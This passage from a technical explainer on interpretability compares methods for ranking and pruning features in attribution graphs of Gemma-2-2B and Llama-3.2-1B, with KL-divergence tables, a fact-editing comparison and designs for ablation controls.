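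A researcher can do the same with a real graph by stopping the series early and checking which nodes change rank. Testing a node with an intervention matters more when it ranks high only because of long paths than when it ranks high through short ones. But a path with few steps can still cross many layers, because a single edge can skip most of the model, so the researcher should also check how many layers lie between the node and the output.

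The results don't contradict the successful interventions in published case studies, because those interventions test less precise claims. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode, check only the direction of the response, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

### Keeping only the top-ranked features

Another way to assess a ranking is to keep only its top features and compare the resulting output with the original model's. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compares five rankings this way. The aim is to select features before paying for one language model to describe them and another to check the descriptions. Describing and checking a feature costs about 2.35 cents, so processing all 4,188 features active on an average Llama-3.2-1B prompt would cost $98, compared with $2.35 for the top 100.

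Their main method, feature attribution patching (FAP), compares a prompt with a corrupted version of it. It scores feature f at token position t by

S(f, t) = Σₛ [Δa(f, t) × W(f, s)] · g(s)

Here Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, and W(f, s) is the vector that the feature writes to location s in the model. The gradient g(s) estimates how much a small change at s would alter the chosen output measure. The score is large if the feature's activation differs between the prompts and the vector it writes points in a direction that affects this measure. FAP ranks features by the absolute value of this score and needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt.

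A second version, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders features close to the cut-off. It tests each with up to eight features that rank safely above the cut-off and calculates

synergy = effect of both − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

A feature moves up the ranking if its typical synergy is positive. In one example, a Llama feature for tokens starting with J moved up from just below the cut-off. It had positive synergy with a feature for given names, because together they helped the model handle names such as "Jacob". Its synergy with a feature specific to "Jacob" was negative, which suggests the two overlap.

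The other three methods rank features by activation, by the effect of patching each one separately, and by relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with different rules for passing credit backwards through the network.

Chen and colleagues tested budgets of 50 to 800 features per prompt, counting a feature once for each position where they kept it. The table shows the average KL divergence from the original model (lower is better) on 2,000 prompts where the model has to name the person receiving an object.

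| Model and ranking | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, FAP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, FAP-Synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, relevance patching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, single-feature patching | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, activation | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
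| Llama-3.2-1B, FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, relevance patching | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, single-feature patching | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

FAP-Synergy helps most at 50 features, where it performs about as well as FAP does with 75. At 100, its advantage is only 0.01. By 400 features, both versions of FAP and relevance patching give almost the same results. Their results also converge on a second task, completing documentation for Python functions, where they differ by at most 0.03 with 400 or more features.

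Because these three methods converge, the choice between them matters little for large graphs. But a set of 400 features is too large for most people to read, and the exact order matters more at the smaller sizes they can read. Ranking by activation or by single-feature patching leaves a much larger divergence than these three methods, even at 800 features.

### Why changing one feature often has no effect

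Chen and colleagues found that most features had no measured effect when patched one at a time, although this seems like the most direct way to find the important ones. On average, only 185 features per Gemma prompt and 255 per Llama prompt had any measured effect, or about 4% and 6% of the active features. Beyond these features, the ranking is effectively random.

Chen and colleagues attribute the missing effects to redundancy and compensation. Suppose feature X adds 3 to a logit and also keeps a backup feature Y switched off. When X is ablated, Y switches on and adds the same 3. Ablating X alone therefore doesn't change the logit, even though X supplied the full 3 in the original run and its influence score includes that contribution. Near-duplicate features cause a milder version of this problem, because removing one leaves most of the mechanism in place.

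Running out of measurable effects explains at most part of the poor results. On Llama, the divergence falls only from 1.26 to 1.22 between 50 and 200 features, although 255 features have an effect. Another likely reason is that the ranking favours features that nothing else can replace. If the model needs at least one of two interchangeable features, a ranking by single ablations can leave out both.

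If intervening on a feature has no visible effect, the feature may be redundant, but it may also be irrelevant to the task, or its effect may be too small for the test to detect. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations before the output changed much. In the "DAG" prompt, reversing the activation of the feature that promotes an A in the right place had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a visible one.

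### Comparing influence with other rankings

None of the five rankings in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* uses the path-summed influence of an attribution graph. FAP comes closest, because its gradients account for indirect effects. But it depends on a corrupted prompt, and it drops the signs of effects only after adding them up. The experiments therefore can't show whether influence would select a better set of features than FAP.

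Friedman and Song (2026) test path-summed influence in *Circuit-Diff*. They edit a fact in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and build attribution graphs before and after the edit. Their ranking selects features whose activation and influence change after the edit. They compare it with rankings of the whole graph by influence and by activation, and with random selection.

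They then used constrained patching to change the selected features in the unedited model. Single features rarely moved the logit much, but groups did. For 24 edits, they compared groups of equal size, using the top 5% from their own ranking to set the size:

| Aim of the intervention | Features that change most | Features with most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer's logit | +9.98 | +5.90 |
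| Lower the old answer's logit | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer's logit, after filtering out small changes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Influence did about as well as the specialised ranking, or better, at finding features that support the model's current answer, which is what pruning needs. It did worse at finding features that could produce a different answer. The test favours large effects because Friedman and Song chose the intervention strength and range of layers that worked best for each group of features. It shows how far a group can push the output but doesn't measure how much of the original answer depends on that group.

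### Testing the retained and dropped features

To test a particular pruned graph, a researcher can compare three ablations in the original model:

1. Ablate all the retained features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the term comprehensiveness for the drop in a prediction after removing its top features.
2. Ablate all the dropped features and keep the retained ones. The same work calls the drop in this case sufficiency, so a small drop means that the retained features are nearly enough.
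3. Ablate a random set of dropped features with the same number of features in each layer as the retained set. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a control matched in this way. Repeat this with several random sets, since one may contain an important feature by chance.

Measure both the KL divergence and the change in the predicted token's logit. The results have different meanings depending on the combination:

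| Retained set ablated | Dropped set ablated | Random set ablated | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | Small change | Small change | The retained features matter and are nearly sufficient |
| Large change | Large change | Small change | The retained features matter, but pruning also removed something important |
| Large change | Either | Equally large change | The ranking does no better than chance at finding features that matter |
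| Small change | Large change | Small change | The ranking is poor or the threshold is too strict |
| Small change | Small change | Small change | Each set can replace the other, or the output depends little on either |

In the last case, ablating both sets together would distinguish the two explanations. If the output then changes a lot, either set can make up for the loss of the other. If it doesn't, the answer reaches the output mostly through attention, directly from the tokens, or through the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder missed.

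At default settings, the dropped set is roughly nine times as large as the retained set, so ablating it may disrupt the model just because so many features are missing. The dropped set therefore needs its own random control of the same size, drawn from all features. Matching on total activation as well as layers would make both controls stricter. Parekh's patching test of consensus circuits also included a control matched on influence.

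Constrained patching doesn't suit this test if the features are spread over the whole model, because a range covering them all would hold nearly every MLP output fixed and block most indirect effects. Iterative patching avoids this but introduces more transcoder error. Another option is to test several shorter ranges of layers separately.

Researchers can also replace activations with those from another prompt (patching) instead of setting them to zero (ablation). *LAWFUL* (2026) defines two patching tests, one that changes only the components in a circuit and one that changes only those outside it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that patching a component can be enough to reverse a decision even when ablating it is not. For example, if a component's activation is 1 on this prompt and 5 on another, patching changes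 it by 4 and ablation changes it by 1.

The sign of the change in the logit also matters. In the small graph, ablating the retained features P and R lowers L, while ablating the dropped feature Q raises it, so pruning removed a feature that suppresses L.
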